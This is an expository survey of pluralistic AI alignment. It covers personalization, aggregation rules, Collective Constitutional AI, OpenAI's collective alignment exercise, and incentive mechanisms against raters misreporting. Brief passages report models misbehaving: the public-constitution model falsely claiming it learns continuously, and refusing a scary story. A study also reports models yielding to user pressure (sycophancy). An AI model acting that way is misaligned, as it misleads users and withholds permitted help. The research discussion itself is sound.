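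A common worry is that personalization will confirm what people already believe. If a user prefers answers that agree with them, the system will supply more of them, and the user will have fewer chances to show interest in anything else. Halpern and colleagues cite the risk of "echo chambers" as a reason to use a small shared ensemble instead, but they didn't test whether personalization creates them or whether an ensemble prevents them. Letting users choose their favorite policy could also create echo chambers. The risk depends on what the system adapts. Length, detail and formatting were the most common causes of disagreement in the everyday requests that Zhang, Wang and colleagues studied, and a developer can personalize these without changing which facts or arguments a user sees.

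Personalization can't settle a decision that several people share. Suppose two friends rate a Thai restaurant 10 and 3, and a pizzeria 6 and 6. Choosing the highest total favors the Thai restaurant, but the MaxMin principle favors the pizzeria because it is better for the less satisfied friend. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (Du, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus on 1,200 cases in which these two rules favored different options. When the request didn't mention who should decide between the friends' interests, the models recommended one option in 93% to 98% of cases. When the users said they wanted to decide themselves, the models almost always explained the alternatives and asked them to choose.

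### Which aims researchers measure

Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works on pluralistic alignment and related topics, published up to October 14, 2026. Only 29 of them stated one of the three aims and measured it against real people's views. The table counts those works by aim and by the people they used for comparison. The entries add up to 38 because some works appear more than once.

| Aim | Whole population | Countries or regions | Subgroups |
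|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Steerable | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Distributional | 3 | 10 | 5 |

The Overton aim is the least measured, perhaps because it is harder to test. Opinion polls already supply the percentages needed to test the distributional aim, but testing the Overton aim requires someone to collect and check the range of reasonable positions on each question. No work in the review measured whether a model's answers cover the positions held within a particular country or subgroup. The counts depend on the review's search and inclusion rules, which may have missed such work.

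The table lists pairwise-calibrated ensembles under the distributional aim. The review cites MaxMin-RLHF and MixDPO but counts neither as a test of any of the three aims. Raising the worst-off group's score is a separate goal and, as Wu and Bodhwani point out, may not preserve the range of views in the population. Evidence that such a method makes a minority more satisfied therefore does not show that the model represents that minority's opinions.

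### Safety limits and who sets them

All three aims allow a model to leave some views out. Sorensen and colleagues define a reasonable answer as one that has suggestive but inconclusive evidence, or that a significant part of the population agrees with, and they allow further top-down restrictions, such as safety rules. They would also let developers refuse to steer a model toward hate speech. The distributional aim needs a limit too, because a model that copies a population will repeat a harmful view in proportion to how many people hold it.

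Sorensen and colleagues propose one way to decide which answers a chatbot should include, which is to poll people and include every answer with enough support. Suppose a city sets the minimum at 10%, and 3% of residents but 60% of wheelchair users support a position on car-free streets. The chatbot would leave that position out if the poll covered all residents, but include it if the poll covered only wheelchair users. The choice of population and threshold therefore determines which minority views the chatbot mentions.

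Safety rules can be just as contested. A company that applied the standard of Google's experts in the DICES study would block many replies that most of the raters would have allowed. Blocking them may be right if the experts recognize dangers that other people miss, but some of the difference could come from the experts' values.

Halpern and colleagues think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer on highly contested topics. They also warn that frequent refusals make a system less useful, and that an answer meant to be neutral can still frame the issue in one side's favor. A company that decides which topics are too contested is therefore making a value choice before any of these training methods begins. Coyne argues that political controversies call for people with the authority to decide them. Sorting raters into groups or matching their percentages doesn't give raters that authority,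 because the company can still choose the limits and the aggregation rule by itself.

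## Asking the public for principles instead of ratings

Developers can also ask people how a model should behave and turn the answers into written rules that guide training. Constitutional AI can use these rules because its AI judge compares responses using a list of written principles, called a constitution, which people outside the company can write.

### Reasons and roles

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that developers can't tell how people's choices carry over to new cases without knowing the reasons for those choices. If the Community Alignment raters who rejected answers about sustainability had written "stay on topic", it would have been clear that they disliked the digression rather than the subject.

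Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that rules for a shared assistant are different from personal tastes. Suppose a company asks users whether they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Their answers measure how much people would enjoy the feature, but whether the model should have it also depends on the law and on what the company owes the copyright holders. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose training AI systems to meet standards that the people affected negotiate for each system's role. They suggest, for instance, that a good assistant admits when it is unsure what the user wants, leaves hard personal choices to the user, and refuses to harm others. It can still adapt to a user's tastes within those limits.

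Asking the public for principles differs less from RLHF than it sounds. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that raters already apply a standard, because they mostly judge whether a response is helpful or harmless. Another advantage of written rules is that outsiders can read them. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) makes this case for Constitutional AI, contrasting a constitution that the public can debate with the opaque choices of crowdworkers.

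One objection is that people won't agree on the standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that developers could use standards people *would* agree to if they negotiated. That gives a lot of power to whoever decides what people would have accepted. They also argue that people who disagree can often use separate systems without harming one another, and they expect agreement on principles to be much easier than agreement on a single scale for ranking all outcomes. This expectation is plausible, but principles may be easy to agree on partly because they leave the hard cases open.

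### How 1,127 statements became 75 principles

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe what they believe was the first language model fine-tuned on principles collected from the public. Anthropic ran the project with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organization that works on public input into technology. They recruited 1,002 US adults, matched to the population on age, gender, income and region. They could not match on race with the survey company's tools.

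Participants also had to say that they had read news about generative AI in the past four months and had discussed it with friends or family in the past month. Pilot runs without this filter had produced more junk submissions. The researchers assumed the filter wouldn't bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But many people who have heard of a product never discuss it with friends or family. The sample is better described as Americans who were already following AI.

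Participants used a modified version of Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. They had to vote on at least 30 statements before writing one. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 per participant.

The researchers then removed statements that were duplicates, nonsense, hateful, irrelevant or too unclear to understand, which left 275. They counted "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because the model had no means of reporting anything. To choose among the rest, they used a measure called group-aware consensus. Software first sorted participants into groups $G$ that tended to vote alike, and found two, one nearly twice the size of the other. The score of a statement $s$ is the product of the estimated agreement rates in each group:

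$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g \in G} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s).$$

A statement needed a score of about 0.723 to be included. If 86% of each group agrees with a statement, its score is $0.86 \times 0.86 = 0.74$, which is high enough. If 98% of the larger group and 64% of the smaller group agree, overall agreement is again about 86%, but the score is $0.98 \times 0.64 = 0.63$, which is too low for inclusion.

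This process, which *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes as a kind of majority rule, was stricter than that because a statement failed if more than about 28% of either group withheld agreement. But it protected only the two groups that the software found. If a religious minority made up 2% of participants and all its members rejected a statement that everyone else supported, the statement would still score at least 0.94.

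The cutoff was also somewhat arbitrary. Huang and colleagues counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution and took the same number of top-scoring public statements to keep the training comparable. Chance helped determine which statements near the cutoff were included, because the 275 statements received at most about 140 votes each on average, roughly 50 of them from the smaller group. With 50 votes, an agreement rate of 85% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

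### The organizers' influence on the wording

The researchers had written 21 "seed" statements to show the first participants what a usable rule looked like. They think these probably made no material difference, given the number of other statements. However, at least nine of the 75 final principles repeat a seed statement in whole or in part, and five of those nine seeds were based on Anthropic's constitution. Participants were still selective about the seed statements, and those about prioritizing marginalized communities, protecting offensive speech and respecting non-Western perspectives did not make the final list.

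Three researchers merged overlapping statements by hand. For example, they reduced ten statements about bias and objectivity to four. Merging kept an idea from gaining extra weight just because several people had submitted it. It also meant the final list did not show which principles mattered most to people.

Finally, the researchers reworded each statement as an instruction for comparing two responses. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." Most of these changes look harmless, but "The AI should never provide misinformation" became an instruction to choose the response "least intended to provide misinformation." That turned a ban into a comparison and added a condition about intent, so a response that was wrong by accident would not break the rule. Other principles in the list favor accurate responses, which limits the damage.

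Huang and colleagues acknowledge these choices and published the data and code they used to build the constitution, so anyone can try a different cutoff. They didn't test how much merging or rewording the statements differently would change the trained model.

### What the public's constitution changed

About half the concepts in the public constitution also appear in Anthropic's. The public's version puts more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often describes good behavior instead of forbidding bad behavior. Anthropic's version includes cautions about medical, legal and financial advice that have no close match in the public's. It also has four principles about avoiding offense to people from non-Western or less wealthy cultures. The public's version doesn't mention these groups, perhaps because the people sampled were American and had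 little reason to think of users elsewhere.

The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the human feedback on helpfulness. People hired through a data company then talked to two models at once and chose between their responses. The table gives the results as Elo scores, where a larger lead means a higher chance of having a response chosen.

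| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and language questions | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harm (Elo) | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |

Only the gap in harm scores was statistically significant, and just barely. A 22-point lead means winning about 53% of comparisons. The paper calls this score "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another, so it isn't clear which model did better.

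The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias in all nine categories of the BBQ test, which asks questions without giving enough information to answer them and checks whether the model relies on stereotypes. Huang and colleagues suggest that the principle on disability may explain the especially large improvement in that category. Bias scores could also have fallen if the model had become more willing to say that the answer is unknown, which is the unbiased response to these questions.

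Surprisingly, the public's model resembled Americans less than Anthropic's model did on the OpinionQA polls, by 2 to 3 percentage points for every political group. Huang and colleagues attribute this, probably correctly, to the public's model declining more often to give opinions. This fits the argument that people's norms for an assistant differ from their personal views. People with strong opinions about gun control may still not want a chatbot to have any, so researchers can't judge whether a model follows the public's principles by checking whether it shares the public's opinions.

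Sample conversations provide the most direct evidence that the principles affected behavior. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why it was real, while the other model replied that it had no view on "controversial claims". When asked for a very scary story about death, the public's model refused, in line with a principle favoring the response that is "least scary". When asked whether it could learn new things, it replied that it was continuously learning and became smarter with more data, while the other model correctly answered that it could not learn from its conversations. The public's model seems to have given this false answer because it followed a principle favoring responses that show "learning from mistakes and improvement", even though its constitution also includes several principles about honesty.

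The researchers wrote these prompts to bring out differences, so the results don't show how often the models would differ in ordinary use. The study also didn't measure how faithfully either model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025), a later paper on writing constitutions, noted that nobody had yet investigated how well a model trained this way follows a particular principle.

### Working from cases to rules

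OpenAI already had a public document, the Model Spec, describing how its models should behave. In an exercise it published in August 2025, it asked people to judge specific responses and explain their choices, rather than to propose rules. It then looked for places where the Spec should change.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) collected feedback from about 1,000 people in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and others in countries including Mexico, South Africa, India, Kenya and Japan. Participants had to read English but could write in their own language. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. For each prompt, they ranked four responses, three of them written to reflect different realistic opinions, and explained the ranking. They also scored criteria that OpenAI supplied and wrote some of their own.

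OpenAI compared these rankings with the Spec by having a language model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same responses according to the Spec's text. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% agreement depends on how the model interpreted the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the text is open to interpretation and that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced the model's reading. If so, some of the agreement reflects what the model had already learned about people, and a human reading only the document might have ranked the responses differently. The average also doesn't show whether everyone disagreed with the Spec occasionally or a fifth of participants disagreed nearly every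 time. OpenAI focused on preferences that participants shared and left disagreements among them for future research.

OpenAI used two methods to turn the disagreements with the Spec into proposed changes. In one, a language model suggested new wording and kept the suggestions that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a language model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed in one conversation that participants would want the model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated method missed this preference. But no researcher could read every response if many more people took part.

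OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, postponing others and rejecting others on grounds of principle or practicality. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary, reports that the company clarified its rules on political content, declined to allow political content tailored to particular audiences, and put off a decision on erotica for adults. OpenAI explained that participants judged each response in isolation, without weighing risks such as targeted political persuasion on a large scale or users' emotional reliance on a chatbot.

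This concern is reasonable, because someone who ranks a persuasive letter highly hasn't said whether a company should generate millions of them. But participants could have considered that risk if OpenAI had described it to them. OpenAI weighed it only in the internal review, which left the most contested questions to its own staff.

The exercise followed pilot studies that OpenAI described in February 2025, in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behavior and proposed rules. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI lists collective alignment among the forms of public feedback it is still investing in.

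### One word, several meanings

Both exercises found broad agreement. In Anthropic's, the median statement had a polarization score of 0.25, on a scale where 0 means everyone votes the same way and 1 means an even split. A score of 0.25 is equivalent to a vote of about 87 to 13 if nobody abstained. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that public input on AI could transcend partisan divides.

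An alternative explanation is that many of the statements were hard to oppose. Few people would vote against an AI that is kind or tells the truth, and they can support both without having to choose between them. Two statements did conflict. One put the common good above individual rights, and the other put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither got enough support from both groups, so the constitution doesn't address the question.

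Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analyzed what the 1,500 PRISM participants wrote when asked to describe, in two to five sentences, how an AI model should always behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%. But people meant different things by it. Some wanted only verified facts, some wanted the consensus of experts, and others wanted to hear all sides and decide for themselves. A few wanted the truth even where it was unpopular or "politically incorrect".

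These definitions conflict in practice. One principle in the public constitution favors information that "reflects all sides of a situation", and another favors the response "most grounded in facts". The model trained on this constitution agreed with the scientific evidence on the moon landing, which a voter who wanted all sides might have called biased. In PRISM, 18% of participants objected to AI that pushes a position or shows bias, but the specific biases they named were opposite. One complained of a "white male eurocentric viewpoint" and another of a "woke/liberal" one. Both could vote for a rule that the AI must be unbiased and then disagree about whether almost any political answer follows it. In training, the AI judge would decide by its own interpretation of "unbiased".

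Some traits divided people openly. The table shows the two most prominent examples.

| Trait | Participants who mentioned it | In favor | Mixed | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like behavior | 229 | 57% | 10% | 33% |
| Guardrails on content | 162 | 65% | 11% | 23% |

Many people also attached conditions, such as that the AI should never sound human "unless otherwise asked". They couldn't express such a condition by voting to agree or disagree with a statement that leaves it out, or by choosing between two responses.

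These percentages show what came to mind first. The answers averaged 40 words, so someone who didn't mention politeness may have taken it for granted. Two people who independently classified a sample of the answers reached only moderate agreement, 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale conclude that a single reward model is unlikely to capture such varied wishes, though they didn't test this by training one.

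They also checked 50 of PRISM's conversations for errors. Of the twelve responses that made factual claims, nine contained at least one mistake, and in two cases the participant had chosen the answer with the most mistakes. Two cases prove little, but they illustrate an advantage of written principles. People who want accuracy may be unable to recognize it when comparing answers, but a developer following a written principle would check for it anyway.

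### Values through conversation

Moral graph elicitation, which Klingefjord and colleagues proposed in 2024, aims for agreement on more than wording. A language model interviews each participant about a specific situation, such as a user seeking advice about an abortion. It asks what the participant would pay attention to and why, then summarizes the answer as a short description of a value. Other participants then compare pairs of these values and judge whether someone who moved from one to the other would have become wiser. These judgments link the values into a moral graph, and a developer can train a model to follow the values that people judged wisest for each kind of situation.

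This method addresses two weaknesses of voting on general statements by having participants give reasons and by tying each value to a stated context, so "be honest" can mean different things for a frightened teenager and a lawyer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues count it, along with Collective Constitutional AI, as a step toward training models on explicit principles for assistance. They add that such methods still lack a general theory of how people reach fair agreements.

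The interviewing model chooses the follow-up questions and writes the summaries, which gives it some of the influence that the human editors had in Anthropic's project. Few participants will notice if it nudges them toward its own vocabulary. Asking which value is wiser also assumes that people can rank values they don't hold. A devout participant and a secular one may each think that adopting the other's values would be a step backward. The graph then contains conflicting links, and the developer needs an aggregation rule to decide between them.

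### Who has the last word

Anthropic and OpenAI both kept control over how to use the results. Anthropic told participants that they would "play a part in the decision-making processes at a leading AI lab", but the published account includes no commitment to use their constitution in a product. OpenAI said it is less likely to adopt changes to rules that rank higher in the Spec's hierarchy.

Under Coyne's conditions, the participants had no authority over the model, because neither company had agreed to be bound by their answers. The answers were still useful as evidence about public opinion, and a company has good reason to keep a veto when participants haven't considered a serious risk. But if the company can also choose the participants, questions, wording and cutoff, its claim that the public shaped the model needs close scrutiny.

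A company could give up some of this control. It could promise to adopt any proposal that passes a published threshold unless it gives a specific reason for refusing, and let an outside body judge whether the reason is good enough. It could also show participants the final rules, with examples of how the model applies them, and ask whether these match what they meant. OpenAI did not check its final proposals with participants, and Anthropic hired other people to compare its two models, so neither company learned whether the people it had consulted would endorse the result.

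## Incentives for raters to misreport

Reward models, pluralistic training methods and public consultations all rely on people reporting their views honestly. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, warns that raters may be inattentive, strategic or ideologically motivated. Some may want to steer the model, for example toward their own politics, and will misreport whenever that moves its answers their way. Others only want the money, and will click at random or copy a chatbot's answer if they can get away with it. A well-designed bonus may motivate inattentive raters, but those who want to steer the model may give up a few dollars to do so.

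### Lying to change the result

In the earlier example, 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. A reward model ranks responses by Borda score, so B wins with 0.7 to A's 0.6. Supporters of A can make A win by choosing C whenever it is paired with B, even though they prefer B. If a share $f$ of all raters does this, B's score falls to $0.7 - f/2$ while A's stays at 0.6. The scores are equal when $f$ is 20%, a third of A's supporters, and A wins if $f$ is any larger.

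A false report benefits the rater who makes it even if it doesn't decide the outcome. With a drift penalty of $\tau = 0.1$ and a starting model that favors neither A nor B, the optimal policy gives A about 5% of the time when all raters are honest and about 50% of the time when a third of A's supporters lie. Each lie up to that point makes A slightly more likely.

Supporters of B can retaliate by also choosing C over B. They already rank A last, so they can't lower its score, but they can raise C's. If every rater chooses C over B, C wins all its comparisons with B and 40% of those with A. It then scores 0.7 and beats A, so users get C even though every rater prefers B to C.

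### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

An aggregation rule is strategyproof if no rater can ever gain by misreporting. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that if a rule picks one winner from people's rankings, and at least three options can win, it is strategyproof only if it always picks the favorite of one fixed person. Gibbard later extended the result to rules that involve chance. Those rules can also choose that person by lottery, or limit the choice to two fixed options.

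In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) use the theorem to derive a limit on RLHF. They translate an election into a training problem with a single prompt. Each candidate becomes a response, and each voter becomes a rater who values their favorite at 1, their second choice at just under 1 and everything else at almost 0. A strategyproof training method would give a strategyproof voting rule for this election, and that rule would have to take one of the forms the theorem allows.

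Strategyproof methods, which give raters no incentive to misreport, can serve people very badly. Suppose 100 raters each have a different favorite response but all share the same second choice. Giving the shared second choice satisfies all 100 almost completely. A method that follows one rater, even one drawn at random, fully satisfies that rater but gives the other 99 almost nothing. Restricting the choice to two fixed responses is no safer, because both may be worthless to everyone. With $k$ raters, any strategyproof method can therefore fall to $1/k$ of the best achievable welfare.

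Existing methods avoid this limit only because they aren't strategyproof. Kleine Buening and colleagues give a two-rater example for MaxMin-RLHF, which protects the worst-off group. Suppose one response has half the possible detail and half the possible warmth, while another has three quarters of the possible detail and no warmth. The first rater cares only about detail, and the second cares equally about detail and warmth.

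| | Balanced response | Detailed response |
|---|---|---|
| First rater's real value | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| First rater's reported value | 0 | 0.75 |
| Second rater's value | 0.50 | 0.375 |

With honest reports, the method chooses the balanced response, because the worse-off rater would get only 0.375 from the detailed one. If the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like detail, the balanced response appears to be worth nothing to them, and the method switches. (A policy that could mix the two responses would give the detailed one 57% of the time, so the lie would still pay.)

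A single liar can do far more damage in the worst case. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider a method that maximizes the raters' average reward. In their example, all raters but one want a certain response. The remaining rater gets nothing from it and very slightly prefers an alternative that is useless to the others. The alternative also has a lot of some feature that nobody cares about, such as emojis. If this rater pretends to care enormously about emojis, the method chooses the alternative, and the others lose almost all their reward for a tiny gain to the liar. When raters compare responses, one of them can fake such a strong preference by always choosing the response with more emojis. But the fake preference has to outweigh everyone else's real ones combined, so this only works if each of the others has a fairly weak preference.

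### Taking the median

To limit the gain from lying, Kleine Buening and colleagues fit a separate reward model for each rater, made up of weights on known features, and take the median of the raters' weights for each feature instead of the average. Suppose five raters give length weights of −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3. The average is 0.6 and the median is 1, so both favor longer responses. If the first rater claims a weight of −20, the average drops to −3 and favors shorter responses, but the median stays at 1. That rater can move the median only by claiming to like length, which moves it further from their true weight. Because comparisons are noisy, the method also calculates a margin of error for each rater's weights and picks the policy that does best under the least favorable weights within those margins.

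The proof assumes that the policy can adjust every feature independently. Only the sign of each median then matters, since the best policy has as much as possible of every feature with a positive weight and as little as possible of the rest. A rater therefore has no reason to lie about one feature to influence another. This assumption is also how the method avoids the $1/k$ limit, because the proof of that limit uses elections with a fixed list of responses. Real features are correlated, however, and a more detailed answer, for example, is usually longer.

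Even under this assumption, the method is only approximately strategyproof. Honesty would always be best if the developer knew each rater's weights exactly, but the developer has to estimate them from a limited number of comparisons. A rater with a weak preference for long answers may appear to prefer short ones, and exaggerating makes that mistake less likely. The most a rater can gain by misreporting shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of features and $n$ is the number of comparisons from each rater, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons. Each rater's comparisons must also cover every kind of response the policy might give, including bad ones, because a lie could push the policy toward any of them.

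The median resists exaggeration, but it also ignores sincere strong preferences. In the earlier Pell Grant example, including the information gains users 3.2 points on average because it matters so much to a minority, but the median user loses 1 point, so the model would leave it out. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that their method approaches the best average welfare as raters and comparisons increase, but the proof assumes that the median converges to the average. This holds if weights are spread symmetrically, but not in the Pell Grant example, however many raters take part.

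### When ordinary RLHF rewards honesty

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that ordinary pooled RLHF is strategyproof if raters' choices involve no randomness. This is compatible with the A, B, C example because the paper makes a different assumption about what the finished model does. In its framework, the model faces pairs of options in the same mix as the training data, and picks from each pair with the probability that the reward model predicts. The table shows those probabilities before and after a third of A's supporters lie.

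| Choice | Everyone honest | A third of A's supporters lie |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 42% | 50% |
| A over C | 78% | 70% |
| B over C | 82% | 70% |

Raters who lie get A over B more often, but they also get C more often. If they value A at 2, B at 1 and C at 0, their average benefit per choice falls from 1.27 to 1.20, so they would have done better to be honest. But a chatbot can give any of the three responses instead of choosing from a given pair, and optimization concentrates on the highest-scoring one, so C hardly ever appears and lying benefits these raters. The optimistic result fits systems that repeatedly choose between two options, such as which of two patients should get a kidney.

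Wojtowicz and colleagues also study random dictatorship, in which a randomly drawn rater settles each choice. Raters do best by reporting honestly, because their reports matter only when they are drawn. In the worst case, the method achieves an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible welfare, for example when a few people care intensely about something and the majority mildly prefers the opposite. In four real datasets, covering kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and Community Alignment, it lost only a limited part of the achievable welfare.

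### Payment when the truth comes out later

For raters who care about money, a developer can try to make honesty the best-paid answer. This is easy if someone will eventually learn the truth. A proper scoring rule is a payment formula that gives people the highest expected pay for reporting their real beliefs. One such rule deducts the squared error. If a rater thinks a claim has probability $p$ of being true and reports $q$, the expected deduction is

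$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2,$$

which is smallest when $q = p$.

Scoring rules that look sensible can reward lying. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) gives an example in which a worker earns 1 point for a report within 0.2 of the outcome (0 or 1), half a point for one within 0.5, and nothing otherwise. A worker who believes the outcome has a 0.6 chance of being 1 expects 0.3 points for reporting 0.6 but 0.6 points for reporting 0.8.

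Hao and Duan use squared error in a mechanism for crowd workers whose feedback a platform collects in rounds. The workers judge questions such as whether a certain road was congested between 5:20 and 5:40 p.m., and road sensors later reveal the answer. Honest workers earn influence instead of money. Each worker $i$ has a weight in the combined judgment that the platform uses for DPO, and after each round the platform updates it:

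$$w_i^{t+1} = w_i^t\,\big(1 - \alpha \times \text{average squared error}\big).$$

In the method Hao and Duan analyze, every worker's weight shrinks, but accurate workers' weights shrink more slowly. They prove that honesty gives a worker the most expected influence over time under this method. By contrast, a worker can gain from exaggerating under the standard Hedge method, which shrinks weights exponentially. A worker can also gain from siding with the majority under a common statistical method that estimates workers' reliability from their agreement with one another.

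They also prove that over $T$ rounds with $N$ workers, the combined judgment's total squared error exceeds the best worker's by at most $3\sqrt{T \ln N / 2}$. With 50 workers and 100 rounds, this bound averages 0.42 per round, which makes it almost meaningless, since always answering 50% gives a squared error of only 0.25. The bound falls to a useful 0.04 per round after 10,000 rounds, but that would take almost two centuries with the weekly rounds that Hao and Duan suggest. Actual performance may be much better than the guarantee.

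### Payment without a right answer

Developers can't directly measure whether a joke is offensive, so the simplest way to check a rater's answer is to compare it with another rater's. Suppose that 20% of jokes offend 60% of raters, and the other 80% offend 10% of raters. Someone offended by a joke will conclude that it is probably one of the widely offensive ones, and on average will expect 40% of other raters to agree. Someone who isn't offended will expect 15% of others to be. If the developer pays raters for matching another rater, even an offended rater does best by answering "fine", because they expect 60% of the others to say that. Paying for agreement therefore suppresses the minority views that a diverse pool of raters is supposed to reveal.

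Peer prediction, which Miller and colleagues introduced in 2005, pays raters in a way that rewards honesty even when they expect most others to disagree with them. For example, the developer might treat the answer "offensive" as a forecast that another rater has a 40% chance of also answering "offensive", and the answer "fine" as a forecast that this chance is 15%. The developer then uses a proper scoring rule to score the forecast against another rater's actual answer. With squared error, a rater who is offended expects to lose 0.24 by answering honestly and 0.30 by lying. But the developer has to know both percentages in advance.

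The Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec introduced in 2004, removes that requirement by asking each rater two things: their own answer, and what share of raters will give each answer. A rater who gives answer $k$ and predicts shares $y_j$ receives

$$\log\frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k} \;+\; \alpha \sum_j \bar{x}_j \log\frac{y_j}{\bar{x}_j}.$$

Here $\bar{x}_j$ is the share of raters who gave answer $j$, $\bar{y}_j$ is the geometric mean of their predictions of that share, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second part. The first part rewards answers that are more common than raters predicted. The second part scores the predictions with a proper scoring rule, which is possible because the shares are known once everyone has answered. The table gives the first part for the joke example, assuming a large pool of honest raters.

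| Answer | Joke offends 60% | Joke offends 10% | Expected by an offended rater | Expected by a rater who isn't offended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Offensive" | +0.80 | −0.50 | +0.28 | −0.37 |
| "Fine" | −0.54 | +0.09 | −0.29 | +0.03 |

Both kinds of rater expect a higher score if they answer honestly. With $\alpha = 1$, all the scores add up to zero, so a developer would add each rater's score to a base payment.

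Prelec's guarantee requires a large pool of raters with a shared prior, meaning they start with the same beliefs about how people will answer and differ only because of their own reactions. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which uses peer prediction to train language models, calls this assumption unrealistic. The assumption fits value pluralism particularly badly. A member of a small religious minority who finds a joke blasphemous may already know that hardly anyone else will, so they learn nothing about the rest of the pool from their own reaction.

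The assumption is easier to defend when the "raters" are copies of one model. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) sampled several answers to each true-or-false question from a model, along with predictions of how the other samples would answer, and used the Bayesian truth serum as the training reward. Training reduced how often the model gave in to user pressure from 23% to 4%, even though the researchers supplied no correct answers. The result is useful for training, but it doesn't test whether the payments would make people honest.

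### Mechanisms for preference comparisons

In *Carrot and Stick*, Chen, Feng and Yu (2024) designed a payment for preference comparisons that needs no predictions. Suppose a rater compares responses $a$ and $a'$. The developer finds one person who compared a third response $a''$ with $a'$, and another who compared $a''$ with $a$. If the rater chose $a$, then $a$ is probably better, so $a''$ is more likely to beat $a'$ than $a$. The rater earns a bonus if $a''$ beat $a'$, and pays a penalty of the same size if $a''$ beat $a$. If the rater chose $a'$, the bonus and penalty switch. A rater who answers at random earns nothing on average.

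Chen and colleagues used 249 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi to calculate what they would have earned under the proposed payment method. More than 75% would have received a positive payment for their real preferences, compared with about 50% if everyone had answered at random. They chose a group with similar tastes, women aged 30 to 49 who mostly grew up in the same part of Japan, because their proof assumes that raters are alike. They warn that the method may fail for polarized opinions.

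The method can fail badly when its assumptions are violated, as they are in the A, B, C example. Suppose a supporter of A is comparing A with B, and the bonus and penalty are both 2. If the rater honestly chooses A, the bonus depends on C beating B, which never happens, and the penalty depends on C beating A, which happens 40% of the time. The expected payment is therefore −0.8, whereas choosing B would earn an expected +0.8. The 60% majority who prefer A would earn more by misreporting their preference.

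Companies can also hide questions with known answers among the ordinary ones. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) studies bonuses for raters who pass such a test. Its theory implies that the hidden questions should have nearly certain answers and look like the rest of the work. In experiments with real incentives, these questions revealed raters' behavior better than ordinary attention checks. They can catch raters who aren't reading, but not those who read carefully and lie only on contested topics.

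Comparing raters' answers with an expert's works poorly for preferences, because raters can legitimately differ. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking whether each rater's answers are consistent with one another instead. This avoids penalizing raters with unusual but stable views, but it also fails to catch a rater who always picks the longer response without reading either one.

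### Raters who can copy an AI

Payment for accuracy becomes less effective as AI improves. In many labeling jobs, an AI suggests an answer and a person checks it. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, point out that if the AI is almost always right, a rater who accepts every suggestion is also almost always right. Suppose a rater's effort $e$ runs from 0 to 1, equals the chance of catching a mistake, and costs $e^2/2$. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, the developer must pay 5 for each correct answer to get an effort of 0.5. If it is wrong 1% of the time, the payment rises to 50. Yin and colleagues prove that any payment based only on accuracy, including payment for agreeing with other raters, must grow without limit as AI mistakes become rarer.

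Their remedy is for the developer to plant mistakes in the AI's suggestions. If the developer does this in 5% of tasks and pays a bonus of 10 for each planted mistake that the rater corrects, the rater again chooses an effort of 0.5. The bonuses cost an average of only 0.25 per task, however good the AI is. The planted mistakes have to resemble natural ones, or raters will learn to check only the tasks that look suspicious. The developer also has to know the right answer to each task where it plants a mistake, so the method doesn't work for contested questions.

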